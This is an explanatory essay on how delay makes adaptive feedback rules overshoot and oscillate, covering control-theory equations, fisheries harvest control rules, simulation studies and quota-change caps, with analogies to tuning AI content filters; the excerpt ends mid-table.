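# Oscillation and lag in adaptive feedback rules for governing AI behavior

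## How delay makes a correcting rule overshoot

An adaptive feedback rule tightens or loosens a constraint in response to monitoring. Fisheries agencies set catch quotas this way, using surveys of fish stocks. A company that runs an AI chatbot could do the same with the filter that screens requests, making it stricter when reports of misuse rise and more lenient when users complain that it blocks harmless questions. The main appeal is that nobody has to know the right setting in advance. But monitoring and changing the constraint both take time, so each correction responds to conditions that have already changed. The rule may then correct too late or too far, or keep swinging between too strict and too lax.

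Engineers and mathematicians know a good deal about when delay makes a correcting rule overshoot in simple systems, and other researchers have measured the effect in a few real ones. No study seems to have tested a fisheries-style rule on an AI system. Any lesson for AI governance drawn from fish, plants or equations is an inference by analogy.

In *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), the systems analyst Donella Meadows recalled a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap. A bather who finds the water cold turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, and turns it further. By the time warm water arrives, the pipe already holds a minute's worth of hotter water, which turning the tap back can't cool. The bather then turns the tap towards cold, waits, turns it again, and overshoots in the other direction.

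The bather is following an informal feedback rule. Strictly, a *feedback rule* is fixed in advance and changes a constraint according to a measured signal. The *monitoring signal* is the measurement the rule acts on. For the bather it is the temperature of the water on the skin, and in other systems it might be a fish survey, a violation rate or a count of user complaints. The *target* is the value at which the rule is supposed to hold the monitored quantity. The *delay* is the time from a change in the governed system until the rule's response takes effect. The *gain* is how strongly the rule responds to a given deviation from the target. A bather who turns the tap a long way because the water is slightly cool has a high gain.

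*Overshoot* means passing the target because the correction lasted too long or was too strong. *Oscillation* means repeated swings above and below the target, which may die out, persist or grow. *Hysteresis* means that a system's response depends on its history, so an effect that appears when its cause reaches a certain level does not disappear when the cause returns to that level.

### Old data and slow responses

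A correction can be late for two reasons. With a pure delay, the rule acts on old data, such as an accurate figure from last month. With a slow response, the data are current, but the constraint or the governed system takes time to change. Meadows counted both as causes of swings. Her example of a slow response is electricity supply. A plant takes several years to build and then runs for perhaps thirty, so the industry alternates between too much capacity and too little, even when it works hard at forecasting. She gave no figures for these swings, so her account is best read as a practitioner's observation.

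Pure delays add up wherever they occur in the loop. If a report arrives a month late and the order based on it takes effect a month late, the total delay is two months. Whether anyone knows about the delay matters more than where it occurs. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) points out that a designer can compensate for a known delay, but that worn parts, faults and sluggish actuators (the devices that carry out a controller's commands) can add more delay later. By analogy, a rule that worked well when staff reviewed reports within a day may start to oscillate when reviews take a week, even though nobody has changed the rule.

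### The continuous model

The simplest mathematical version has one quantity, one gain and one delay. Let u(t) be the deviation from the target at time t. The rule pushes the deviation back towards zero at a rate proportional to what the deviation was D units of time ago:

u′(t) = −b · u(t − D)

Here b is the gain and D the delay. Peet (2018), in *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations*, uses the shower to introduce this equation. The bather turns the knob at a rate proportional to the temperature error, and D is the length of the pipe divided by the speed of the water. Without the delay, any positive gain brings the temperature smoothly to the target, and a higher gain just does it faster. With the delay, what decides the outcome is the product bD. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the ranges, for a deviation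 that has been constant up to the moment the rule starts:

- When bD is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the deviation shrinks to zero and never crosses the target.
- When bD lies between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the deviation crosses the target again and again, but the swings die out.
- When bD equals π/2, there are swings that neither shrink nor grow.
- When bD is above π/2, the swings get ever wider.

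To find the lower limit, suppose the deviation decays smoothly as e^(−rt). Substituting this into the equation gives r · e^(−rD) = b. The left side is largest at r = 1/D, where it equals 1/(eD), so if b is larger than that, no smooth decay satisfies the equation. To find the upper limit, suppose the deviation is a steady wave, cos(ωt). The wave's rate of change is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the wave itself, so the equation holds only if the delay is a quarter of a cycle. This requires ωD = π/2 and ω = b, hence bD = π/2. One full cycle therefore lasts four times the delay.

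Peet notes that any bather who is "sufficiently impatient" will get scalded. In a shower with a one-minute lag, a bather who corrects at a rate of up to 37 percent of the error per minute never overshoots. Above 157 percent per minute, the water swings between increasingly hot and cold extremes.

The four-delay cycle can help to identify delay as the cause of an oscillation, and it does not depend much on the details. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (Noronha, Kaneko and Fujimoto, 2026) explains why. The direction in which the quantity is moving now depends on where it was one delay ago, so it continues past the target for one delay before turning back. A symmetrical cycle has four stretches between a crossing and a turning point, each lasting one delay.

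The researchers studied the root of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, which grows in waves on a flat gel. The root senses gravity within about a minute, but the hormone gradient that bends it takes about two hours to form. They measured the length of root in one wave from photographs, and it agreed with the length predicted from the growth speed and a cycle lasting four times the delay. The speed and the delay are estimates, and the waves were much clearer on tilted plates than on vertical ones, so the result supports the rule in one organism but doesn't test it precisely.

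The equation can also be used to compare old data with a slow response. Suppose the rule acts on a fading average of past readings, with the most recent weighted most heavily. This is mathematically the same as a constraint that drifts gradually towards its intended setting. Here, Haskovec's condition for a return without swings amounts to keeping the gain times the average age of the data at or below 1/4, which is stricter than the 0.37 for a pure delay. In this case, however, the equation becomes that of a damped spring, so any swings die out however high the gain. A single gradual stage can therefore make a rule overshoot, but growing swings require a pure delay or several slow stages in a row.

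### Correcting in steps

Most rules that people write down do not act continuously. An agency sets a quota once a year; a committee reviews a threshold every month. The matching model is

x(t+1) = x(t) − g · x(t−d)

At each step the rule removes a fraction g of the deviation as it stood d steps earlier. The deviation settles to zero when g is positive and below 2 cos(dπ/(2d+1)), a result that Hrabalová and Tomášek credit to Levin and May in *On stability regions of the modified midpoint method*. For the deviation to settle without any swings when the delay is one step or more, g must be at most d^d/(d+1)^(d+1), a stricter limit given by Berezansky and Braverman (2009) in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*.

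| Delay d (steps) | Largest gain with no swings | Gain at which swings stop dying out | Length of a cycle at that gain (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.445 | 14 |

The first step of delay has the largest effect. It halves the gain at which swings stop dying out and cuts the largest gain that produces no swings to a quarter of its value. The cycle lasts a little longer than four times the delay, because the rule holds each decision until the next step, which in effect adds half a step of delay.

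Suppose the rule has a delay of one step, and the deviation has been 10 for two steps when the rule begins to act.

| Gain | Deviation at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9, 1.1, 0.6 | returns without crossing the target |
| 0.5 | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25, 0 | overshoots, then settles |
| 1 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 | swings without end |
| 1.2 | 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9 | swings ever wider |

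In the row with a gain of 1, the old reading is 10, so the rule removes 10 and the deviation falls to zero. At the next step the reading is still 10, because it predates the correction, so the rule removes another 10 and the deviation falls to −10. The next reading is zero, so the rule does nothing, and the −10 shows up in the data only after that. A gain of 1 would be ideal with fresh data, since it removes the whole deviation in a single step, but with data one step old the deviation never settles.

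More frequent reviews help somewhat, even if the delay stays the same. If the delay is one review period, gain times delay can go up to 1 before the swings persist. That limit rises to 1.24 when the delay spans two review periods, and to 1.49 when it spans ten. It can't exceed 1.57, the limit in the continuous model, so reviewing more often can help only so much while the data remain old.

Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019) tested this formula on neural networks in *At Stability's Edge*. When many processors train one network without waiting for each other, each computes its correction from a version of the network that is out of date by the time the correction arrives. The learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, acts as the gain. The researchers trained an image classifier without delay until it settled, then introduced delays of different lengths and raised the learning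 rate until the network left its settled state. The largest learning rate that kept it settled was inversely proportional to the delay, as the theory predicts. In a related experiment, the lowest error came at a rate somewhat below the limit. Their calculations also suggest that when the delay varies at random, the limit is inversely proportional to the average delay.

This is a measurement of delayed correction in an AI system, but it concerns the arithmetic of training, close to a state where the linear equation is a good approximation. A company that adjusts a safeguard according to last month's incident reports has the same structure in principle, but nobody has measured its gain.

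### Proportional, integral and derivative response

So far the rule has used one past value of the deviation. Control engineers distinguish three ways to set the constraint based on deviations. A proportional response sets it according to the deviation's current size, an integral response according to the running total of past deviations, and a derivative response according to how fast the deviation is changing.

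If something keeps pushing the system away from its target, a proportional rule usually settles with some deviation left over, whereas an integral rule's running total keeps growing until the deviation is gone. But an integral rule can swing even when its measurements are immediate. The total grows while the deviation is positive, so the total is highest, and the constraint strictest, just when the deviation reaches zero and the system needs no correction. The deviation then has to spend time below zero to bring the total back down.

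A correcting rule can oscillate even without a delay. Suppose the constraint c reduces the deviation u at a rate equal to c, so u′ = −c, and c accumulates the deviation, so c′ = k · u. Together these give u″ = −k · u, the equation of a frictionless spring, so the deviation oscillates forever with a period of 2π/√k.

Peet's bather is also an integral controller, since the knob's position is the running total of past errors. But the water temperature follows the knob directly and accumulates nothing of its own. A loop with one accumulation swings only if there is also a delay, while two accumulations are enough on their own. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized the same quarter-cycle lag in penalty multipliers, the weights that AI training places on constraint violations, and added proportional and derivative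 terms to damp the resulting swings. A derivative term eases off the correction early when a deviation is shrinking quickly, but it also responds to every random jump in the signal, so designers use it sparingly.

### Hysteresis in the rule and in the governed system

Designers sometimes build hysteresis into a rule on purpose. A filter might switch to a strict setting when violations exceed 10 per thousand requests and back to a lenient one when they fall below 10. If the true rate hovers around 10, small fluctuations keep switching the filter back and forth. The usual remedy is to separate the thresholds, so that the filter tightens above 10 but loosens only below 5. At a rate of 7, the filter is then strict or lenient depending on which threshold the rate crossed last.

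The gap between the on and off thresholds prevents flicker but doesn't compensate for delay. *Switching Controller Synthesis for Delay Hybrid Systems under Perturbations* (2021) gives the example of a water tank whose heater switches on and off to keep the temperature between 20 and 90 degrees. Measuring the temperature, sending the signal and carrying out the command all take time, during which the water can pass the threshold. If the water warms by two degrees a minute and these steps take three minutes in total, a heater set to switch off at 90 degrees will switch off at 96. The thresholds therefore have to be inside the safe range by at least as much as the system can change during the delay.

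Hysteresis in the governed system, by contrast, is usually unwelcome because damage outlasts its cause. An overused resource does not recover when use drops back to its earlier level, and users who left a service because of its restrictions may not return when those restrictions end. Meadows warned that an overlong delay in a system with a threshold for such damage leads to overshoot and collapse.

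When a deviation can do permanent damage, a stable gain may still be too high. In the table above, a gain of 0.5 is stable because the swings die out, but the deviation reaches −2.5 before they do. If permanent damage begins at −2, it happens before the system settles. A rule for such a system needs a gain low enough to keep the first overshoot within bounds. The cautious choice is the gain that gives no overshoot, which in this example is 0.25, rather than anything up to the stability limit of 1.

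### What the linear model leaves out

The equations assume an exact signal, but real surveys and incident counts contain random error, and a rule with a high gain responds to that error as strongly as to a real deviation. Noise also keeps starting new swings in a system whose swings would otherwise die out. This may explain why Meadows says that delays can be too short and lead to "chasing your tail", even though fresher data never make the rule less stable in the linear model. When the signal is noisy, a rule that waits and averages several readings may do better, though it acts on older data.

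Noise can also hide oscillation caused by delay. In simulations by Noronha and colleagues, the four-delay cycle was still recognizable under weak noise, but above a certain noise strength its timing began to jump and the regular pattern faded. An irregular record therefore doesn't prove that delay is harmless.

The linear model's swings can widen without limit because it has no caps, but a real filter can't go beyond blocking everything or nothing. When Noronha and colleagues replaced the proportional response with several that level off or weaken for large deviations, the growing swings became a steady cycle, still about four delays long. The size of the cycle increased with gain times delay in the original root model. When gain times delay exceeds π/2, a real system should therefore be expected to keep alternating between two extremes, which people may well mistake for a series of separate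 policy errors.

The model's most serious omission is probably how people respond to the rule. It treats the gain and the delay as constants and assumes that nobody in the governed system knows about the rule. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, derives the same π/2 limit for a model of a regulator that punishes on the basis of old observations. In that model, the gain b is the product of the cost of punishment, the steepness of the regulator's response, and a factor that is largest when the population is evenly mixed. A regulator that responds more sharply therefore raises the gain and shortens the delay the system can tolerate. This result holds for small deviations from balance and for people who gradually shift towards whatever benefits them most. People who notice the lag can also time their behavior to the lenient periods,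 which makes the rule's oscillation one of the things they respond to.

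## Fishing quotas set from old data

Fisheries agencies publish their rules, stock estimates and quotas, so an outsider can work out how old the data behind each decision were. The effect of that delay on a stock is harder to establish. Nobody can repeat the same years of fishing with a different delay, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

### From stock estimate to quota

A *harvest control rule* is a pre-agreed formula that turns an estimate of a fish stock into a catch limit or a fishing rate. The estimate is usually of the spawning stock, the total weight of fish mature enough to breed. The fishing rate, F, is how fast fishing kills fish. If nothing else killed them, a year of fishing at rate F would remove a fraction 1 − e^(−F) of the stock, or about a third when F is 0.4.

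Most rules refer to two levels of biomass. Below the *limit point*, the stock probably produces fewer young fish. The rule starts to lower the fishing rate when biomass falls below a higher level, the *trigger point*. Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues (2016) explain in *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management* that the limit is a scientific threshold, whereas the margin above it reflects how much risk policymakers will accept. A common choice is to set the trigger point where the stock has a 95 percent chance of actually being above the limit.

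In its simplest form the rule is

F = F_target × min(1, B / B_trigger)

where B is the estimated spawning stock. Kvamsdal and colleagues give the example of cod in the Barents Sea. The basic rule there, before several exceptions, was a fishing rate of 0.4 whenever the spawning stock reached 450,000 tonnes, and a proportionally lower rate below that. At 360,000 tonnes the rate would be 0.32.

The formula has a higher gain when the stock is small. Above the trigger, a 10 percent drop in the estimate lowers the quota by about 10 percent, because the same rate applies to fewer fish. Below the trigger, the rate falls as well, so the quota drops by about 19 percent. This protects a depleted stock, but it also roughly doubles the effect of an estimation error on the quota.

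Iceland's cod rule has a lower gain. According to *COD Gadus morhua*, advice from the country's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, the quota is the average of last year's quota and 20 percent of the current reference biomass, which gave 201,674 tonnes for the 2026/27 fishing year. Last year's quota was set the same way, so the rule in effect averages current and past stock estimates, with less weight on older ones. This makes its data about a year older on average.

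Cod on the Faroe Plateau provide an example of one turn of the loop. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the northeast Atlantic, published its advice for 2026 on 28 November 2025. The steps in ICES (2025) were these:

1. Catch statistics for 2025 ran only to the end of September, so ICES extrapolated them to a full-year figure of 9,514 tonnes.
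2. It forecast the spawning stock for 2026. For the youngest fish it had no measurement, and used the median of resampled estimates from 2013 to 2023.
3. The rule multiplied the target rate by the ratio of the 2026 stock to the trigger point. The result was a fishing rate of 0.34, against 0.58 in 2025.
4. At that rate, the forecast stock would yield 6,075 tonnes in 2026.
5. ICES expected the spawning stock to be 24 percent larger in 2027, with a 5.7 percent chance of being below the limit.

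The advice of 6,075 tonnes was 113 percent higher than the previous advice, which must therefore have been about 2,850 tonnes. Boats seem to have landed more than three times that much in 2025. A harvest control rule only calculates a catch limit, so the feedback loop works only if someone enforces that limit.

Kell, Pilling and colleagues (2005), in *An evaluation of the implicit management procedure used for some ICES roundfish*, describe a slower timetable than the Faroese one. Catch data for 2001 become available in 2002, when scientists use them to recommend a quota for 2003. That quota affects the spawning stock at the start of 2004, and nobody can detect the effect before 2005, when the data for 2004 arrive. The sequence spans five calendar years, two of which pass before the new quota applies. Adamson and Hilker (2020), in *Resource-harvester cycles caused by delayed knowledge of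 the harvested population state*, cite a consistent figure from the economist D. S. Holland, that action typically lags the data it is based on by at least two years.

Much of the delay comes from laboratory work and paperwork. Wilberg, Wiedenmann and colleagues (2015) report in *Evaluation of Acceptable Biological Catch Harvest Control Rules and Factors Affecting Their Performance* that determining the age of fish from their ear bones can take up to a year. Outside review of the assessment often adds two to three months, and drafting regulations can take another year.

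Fish stocks also respond slowly. In June 2026 a Norwegian-Russian working group raised its catch advice for Barents Sea cod by 16 percent, to 312,667 tonnes for 2027. Kjøllesdal, in *Slight increase in advice for Northeast Arctic cod*, attributes the increase to fish that hatched in 2021 and were on their way into the stock. A quota that protects spawning fish this year may therefore take about six years to produce a larger catch.

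### Testing the rule and the delay together

Fisheries scientists test harvest control rules by closed-loop simulation, which they call management strategy evaluation. An operating model represents the real stock and the fleet. In each simulated year, the program draws imperfect data from that model, estimates the stock from those data alone, and applies the rule to get a quota. It then subtracts the quota from the modeled stock and draws the next year's data from what remains. The researchers know the true size of the modeled stock throughout, but the quota is based only on the estimate.

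An ordinary projection leaves out feedback. It assumes that fishing occurs at the target rate every year, as if an agency could set the rate directly, so errors and delays don't affect the result.

Testing a quota rule on a real fishery would take decades, with no control group, and could destroy the stock. In the early 1990s the International Whaling Commission used closed-loop simulation to compare possible whaling rules. Punt (2014) reports that the method spread faster after an ICES symposium on uncertainty in 1998, and that the commission for southern bluefin tuna used it to choose a management strategy.

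Holland's *Management Strategy Evaluation and Management Procedures* (OECD, 2010) describes two faults in recommended catches that make such tests necessary. The recommendations often fluctuate because of assessment errors, even when the stock has hardly changed, and they often react too slowly because of lags. Averaging over more years reduces the fluctuation but slows the reaction further, and only a simulation that includes the stock, the measurement and the rule can show how much averaging suits a particular fishery.

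Kell and colleagues applied the method to eight stocks of cod, haddock, whiting, saithe and hake. ICES had no formal rule for these stocks, so the researchers reconstructed one from its working practice. The simulated agency set each quota to reduce fishing to a precautionary target rate, over two years if the rate had to fall by more than half. Each 30-year simulation started from the 2001 ICES assessments, with 100 runs for each treatment. The median results with the full procedure were as follows.

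| Stock | Target fishing rate | Actual rate in 2000 | Spawning stock after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea cod | 0.65 | 0.83 | below its limit |
| North Sea haddock | 0.64 | 0.92 | below its limit |
| North Sea saithe | 0.40 | 0.29 | below its limit |
| North Sea whiting | 0.61 | 0.45 | below the level the target implies |
| Southern hake | 0.27 | 0.27 | slightly above that level |
| Northern hake | 0.20 | 0.31 | above that level |
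| Western Baltic cod | 0.60 | 1.15 | above that level |
| Eastern Baltic cod | 0.16 | 1.00 | above that level |

To find out where the trouble came from, the researchers compared three treatments:

- *Target met exactly.* The fishing rate equals the target every year, as in an ordinary projection.
- *Perfect assessment.* The agency knows the past state of the stock exactly, but still has to forecast, and to set quotas on the real timetable.
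- *Full procedure.* The agency has to estimate the stock from catch records and an index of catch per unit of fishing effort, which has an error of 30 percent.

When the target was met exactly, North Sea cod recovered above the limit with high probability and stayed at the expected level. With a perfect assessment, the stock fell below the limit in some runs in the short to medium term. With the full procedure, the stock collapsed within a few years in many runs, and it did not later settle at the expected level.

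Northern hake, by contrast, recovered more slowly with the perfect assessment, and the stock still had a high probability of being below its limit in the medium term. With the full procedure, it recovered sooner and eventually had more fish than expected. Assessment errors can evidently raise or lower a stock, so a good outcome in one fishery is weak evidence that the procedure works.

### Why perfect knowledge of the past was not enough

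Kell and colleagues attribute the crashes under perfect assessment to time lags. They do not follow any run step by step, but their set-up suggests how the crashes happen. The agency sets a quota in tonnes from a forecast. Suppose it expects 100,000 tonnes of fish and allows a catch of 40 percent, or 40,000 tonnes. If few young fish survive and there are only 70,000 tonnes in the sea, the same quota takes 57 percent of them and leaves 30,000 tonnes, half of the 60,000 the agency expected to remain.

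If this happens in 2003, the 2004 quota can't account for it, because that quota is based on data from 2002. The agency therefore sets a second quota that is too high, this time for a much smaller stock. The 2005 quota is the first to reflect the damage. Measuring the stock exactly in 2001 or 2002 would not prevent this.

The simulated fleet also caught its whole quota unless the fishing rate reached 2.5, which would kill about nine in ten fish within a year. Real boats might stop earlier because searching for the last fish is expensive. But the researchers also left out catches above the quota and false catch reports, which would make matters worse.

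The saithe result probably has less to do with delay. Kell and colleagues point out that a fishing rate of 0.40, which was supposed to be precautionary, would by itself drive the stock down to its limit, so a rule with that target would fail even with up-to-date data. The comparison of treatments doesn't isolate the effect of delay for the other stocks either. Going from an exactly met target to a perfect assessment adds the delay, forecast errors and the conversion into tonnes at once, and the researchers did not run the same procedure with shorter lags.

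Their experiment shows, at least within the model, that better measurement is not enough to fix the problem. They add that nobody could have predicted the procedure's performance from the stock data or the assumptions alone.

Real North Sea cod have also done badly. According to *Gjev todelt kvoteråd om nordsjøtorsk også i år* (2026), a notice from Norway's Institute of Marine Research, two of the three sub-stocks are below the critical level. This doesn't confirm the simulation, because the agencies weren't following a fixed rule, or even their own scientists' advice. Kvamsdal and colleagues note that scientists recommended a moratorium from 2001 onwards, but fishing continued.

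More recently, ICES has sometimes been stricter than its formula. For one of the sub-stocks, the formula would have allowed a catch of 8,670 tonnes in 2026, but ICES advised zero, apparently because the sub-stocks mix at sea. ICES estimated a 44 percent chance that the southern sub-stock would be below its limit in 2027 even if nobody caught any of it.

### Forecasting as a remedy

If old data are the problem, the obvious answer is to estimate what has happened since. Adamson and Hilker tested this in a simple model of a fish stock X and a fishing effort E, which change from one season to the next:

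X(t+1) = X(t) · exp[r(1 − X(t)/K) − q·E(t)]

E(t+1) = E(t) · exp[η(p·q·X(t) − c)]

In the first equation, r is the growth rate of the stock, K is the size at which an unfished stock stops growing, and q is the share of the stock that a unit of effort catches. In the second, p is the price of fish, c is the cost of a unit of effort, and η determines how quickly effort responds to profit. Effort grows when fishing is profitable and shrinks when it loses money.

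These harvesters follow profit, with no quota rule or target, and nobody is trying to protect the stock. The system is in equilibrium when profit is zero, at a stock of X = c/(pq). In the researchers' first example (p = 200, q = 0.01, c = 1.2 and K = 1), that is 60 percent of the unfished level.

Even with current data, the stock and fishing effort swing around this point. Effort stays low for a while after the fish have recovered, so the stock grows too large. Fishing then becomes very profitable, so more boats arrive and drive the stock back down. In the first example, the swings die out. When the harvesters know only last season's stock, the swings grow into cycles in which the fish go unharvested for long periods and are then almost wiped out.

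A one-season delay matters a lot, even though a cycle lasts nearly thirty seasons, because the swings shrink so slowly without it. In the equations, swings near the balance point shrink by only about half a percent per season without delay, but grow by about 2 percent per season with a one-season delay.

The remedy is to extend the latest trend. With data that are τ seasons old, the harvesters act on the predicted stock

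X̂ = X(t−τ) + s · [X(t−τ) − X(t−τ−1)]

where s is the number of seasons they look ahead. When s equals τ, they are estimating the present stock. The second term reacts to how fast the stock is changing, so the forecast adds a derivative response to the loop. For a slow-growing stock, which increases by about 10 percent per season when fish are scarce and nobody harvests them, the results were these:

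| Age of the data (seasons) | Effect of looking ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | Just over one season of foresight ends the cycles; beyond ten seasons, smaller cycles return |
| 3 | Almost three seasons of foresight are needed to end the cycles, and they return at a shorter horizon than with a one-season delay |
| 4 | No amount of foresight ends the cycles, though some of it keeps the stock from falling so low |
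| 8 | The stock always falls below 10 percent of its unfished level during the cycles |
| 10 or more | The stock always runs out |

Looking too far ahead does harm because straight-line projections are unreliable over many seasons. If the stock has grown a little, someone who looks ten seasons ahead multiplies that growth by ten and sends out boats to catch fish that won't be there. Straight-line projections are even less reliable for a fast-growing stock. When the growth rate was ten times higher, data just two seasons old ruled out a stable harvest, and looking more than seven seasons ahead exhausted the stock.

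The model contains no random error, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it would be with real data. If the two latest stock estimates have independent errors of the same size, extending their trend by one season gives a prediction with an error 2.2 times as large. Extending it by ten seasons makes the error about 15 times as large. In the simulations by Wilberg and colleagues, errors in successive biomass estimates were strongly correlated, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.9. Correlated errors make the trend more reliable, but they also tend to make several quotas in a row wrong in the same direction.

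Fisheries agencies already use forecasts. In simulations by Kell and colleagues, an agency that looked two years ahead still let stocks collapse. Adamson and Hilker mention a simulation of flatfish management in which the management procedure itself caused large swings in catch and effort, despite two-season forecasts. Forecasting therefore works as a remedy in a simple model with profit-seeking harvesters, but its value for a quota rule depends on the quality of the forecast. Adamson and Hilker left quotas to later research.

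### Shorter lags, more frequent assessments or a better target

Wilberg and colleagues varied the lag directly. They simulated the rule that fisheries managers use on the Mid-Atlantic coast of the United States, for a fast-growing stock resembling summer flounder and a slow-growing one resembling spiny dogfish. Each run covered 30 years of unregulated fishing followed by 50 years under the rule. The interval between assessments was one, two, three, five, seven or ten years, and the newest data were one, two or three years old when a catch limit took effect. They ran each combination 1,000 times.

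| Simulated stock and data | Catch lost per extra year of lag | Catch lost per extra year between assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing, good data | 2% | 1% |
| Fast-growing, poor data | 4% | 3% |
| Slow-growing, good data | 1% | 2% |
| Slow-growing, poor data | 5% | 3% |

With good data, annual assessments with a three-year lag gave about the same catch as assessments every five years with a one-year lag, and with poor data, the annual assessments did no better than assessments every seven years. An agency that pays for annual assessments but takes three years to act on them is therefore wasting much of that money.

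The risk of overfishing depended more on the interval between assessments. Fishing exceeded the permitted rate in about 25 to 40 percent of years. Extra lag made little difference when assessments were frequent, but at intervals of seven or ten years, each additional year of lag raised the risk by about 6 percent. Some catch limits changed by more than 250 percent when a new assessment arrived, which is the kind of jump that caps on yearly quota changes are meant to prevent.

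These losses are small compared with the collapses that Kell and colleagues found. The two simulations differ in many ways, but the shape of the rule is probably one reason for the difference. The reconstructed ICES procedure aimed at the same fishing rate however small the stock became. The Mid-Atlantic rule leaves room for a late correction. It sets the catch at about 81 percent of the estimated overfishing limit when the stock is healthy, reduces that share when the stock falls below its target, and closes the fishery when the stock reaches a tenth of the target.

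In the same project, rules with larger margins often kept the risk of overfishing below 30 percent and produced a similar or slightly higher long-run catch. Simulations of lake whitefish in the North American Great Lakes gave similar results. Unproductive populations suffered most from infrequent assessments and a one-year data lag, but they gained more from a suitable target rate than from more frequent assessments or removing the lag. Nobody has tested whether this carries over to AI safeguards. If it does, a cautious setting may help more than faster reporting where damage heals slowly.

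Agencies can also shorten the lag. Wilberg and colleagues describe how managers in Alaska reduced it to one year in most of their fisheries. They collect catch reports during the season, set limits two years ahead so that public consultation happens early, and for some species determine the ages of only the fish from the latest survey. In the Mid-Atlantic simulations, using partial age data for the latest year worked about as well as having the full data on time, although it sometimes made very low stocks more likely.

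A short lag matters more if the target has to change. ICES treats its reference points as valid for no more than 5 to 10 years because climate, predators and prey all affect what a stock can sustain, according to its *Advice on fishing opportunities (2023)* (2024). In *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity*, Collie, Bell and colleagues (2026) simulated alternative histories of three stocks under fixed rules and under rules that followed changes in productivity. The adjustable rules kept more fish in the sea when productivity was low and allowed larger catches when it was high. They outperformed fixed rules when changes in productivity were strong and lasted for decades, and when managers could respond quickly. Fixed rules did better when assessment lags were longer or the changes were weaker.

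## Limits on how fast a quota may change

Fishing businesses can't plan around quotas that change sharply with each new assessment, so the industry has long asked for steadier ones. A *change limit* caps how far a constraint, such as a quota, may move in one adjustment. It also seems likely to reduce oscillation when a rule overshoots by correcting too far, because it makes large corrections smaller.

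The usual version compares the advised catch A with last year's quota Q. With a cap of a (0.1 for 10 percent), the new quota is

Q(t+1) = (1 + a) · Q(t), if A(t+1) is higher than that

Q(t+1) = (1 − a) · Q(t), if A(t+1) is lower than that

Q(t+1) = A(t+1), otherwise

The quota is set to the advised catch unless that would change last year's quota by more than the cap, in which case the quota changes by exactly the cap. If last year's quota was 100,000 tonnes and scientists now advise 70,000, a 10 percent cap makes the new quota 90,000.

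The European Commission paid for two simulation studies of this rule. Kell, Pastoors and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of multiple management objectives for Northeast Atlantic flatfish stocks*, covered seven stocks of plaice and sole. Kell, Pilling and colleagues (2006), in *An evaluation of multi-annual management strategies for ICES roundfish stocks*, used the same eight stocks of cod, haddock, whiting, saithe and hake on which they had tested the ICES procedure without caps. They also mention an older objection to limiting quota changes, which is that the number of young fish varies so much from year to year that steady quotas are safe only if they are very low, and that a steadier catch from a varying stock means less steady fishing effort.

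### Caps in closed-loop simulation

The roundfish study compared caps of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the same for increases and cuts, with no cap at all. Each treatment again had 100 runs of 30 years, with the assessment and its delay included. Caps of 30 and 40 percent rarely made much difference. The tighter ones had these effects:

| Stock | Effect of tight caps |
|---|---|
| North Sea cod | 10 and 20 percent caps widened the range of stock and catch; the stock collapsed with or without a cap, but later with one |
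| North Sea haddock | 10 and 20 percent caps widened the range of stock and catch, and the swings lasted longer |
| North Sea saithe | a 10 percent cap made the stock overshoot its target and eventually collapse |
| North Sea whiting | the stock took longer to settle |
| Western Baltic cod | swings were large with or without a cap, but lasted longer with one |
| Eastern Baltic cod | a 10 percent cap reduced the catch during recovery; the stock ended up at the same level |
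| Northern and southern hake | almost none, because quotas seldom changed enough for a cap to apply |

Fishing rates oscillated around the target even without a cap, which Kell and colleagues attribute to the assessment lag. But tighter caps generally made the later swings in stock and catch larger and slower. A fishing business would see smaller changes from year to year but larger ones over a decade or two.

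Saithe is the clearest case of a cap doing damage. This study used a target fishing rate of 0.25, below the 0.40 that had been too high for the stock in the earlier study, and without a cap the stock settled at the expected level. With a 10 percent cap, the quota started low and could rise only slowly, so for years the fleet caught less than the target rate allowed and the stock grew. The quota eventually caught up, but when a run of poor breeding years then reduced the stock, the cap prevented the agency from cutting the quota fast enough.

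Catches were low when the simulations began, so in nearly all cases a 10 percent cap made the other stocks grow faster at first. A tighter cap also improved the medium-term chance that haddock would stay above its limit point. Whether a cap helps or harms therefore depends on whether the quota is too low or too high when the cap takes effect.

In the flatfish study, caps of 20 to 40 percent on quota changes had little effect on catches or stocks, while a 10 percent cap could cause slow cycles. The researchers also ran simulations in which the fishing rate equaled the target, with no assessment or forecast. The stocks then settled quickly, though some oscillation remained under the 10 percent cap. Most of the swings evidently came from the management procedure, but a tight cap could cause some by itself.

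Kell and colleagues concluded that capping the changes doesn't address the root cause, which is the delay in the feedback. But they didn't reject caps, because the looser caps did little harm. For the same reason, they saw no need to change quotas quickly after every annual assessment, and suggested that a simpler assessment able to follow the overall trend might be enough.

### Why a capped quota keeps falling after the stock has turned

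Suppose poor breeding has halved a fish stock to 100,000 tonnes, and the stock now gains 20,000 tonnes a year before fishing. The advised catch under the rule is 20 percent of the stock, or 20,000 tonnes, which would hold the stock steady. But last year's quota was 40,000 tonnes, and the quota may change by at most 10 percent a year. The data are exact and current, so only this cap can cause trouble.

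| Year | Stock at start | Advised catch | Capped quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 36 |
| 2 | 84 | 16.8 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 71.6 | 14.3 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 62.4 | 12.5 | 26.2 |
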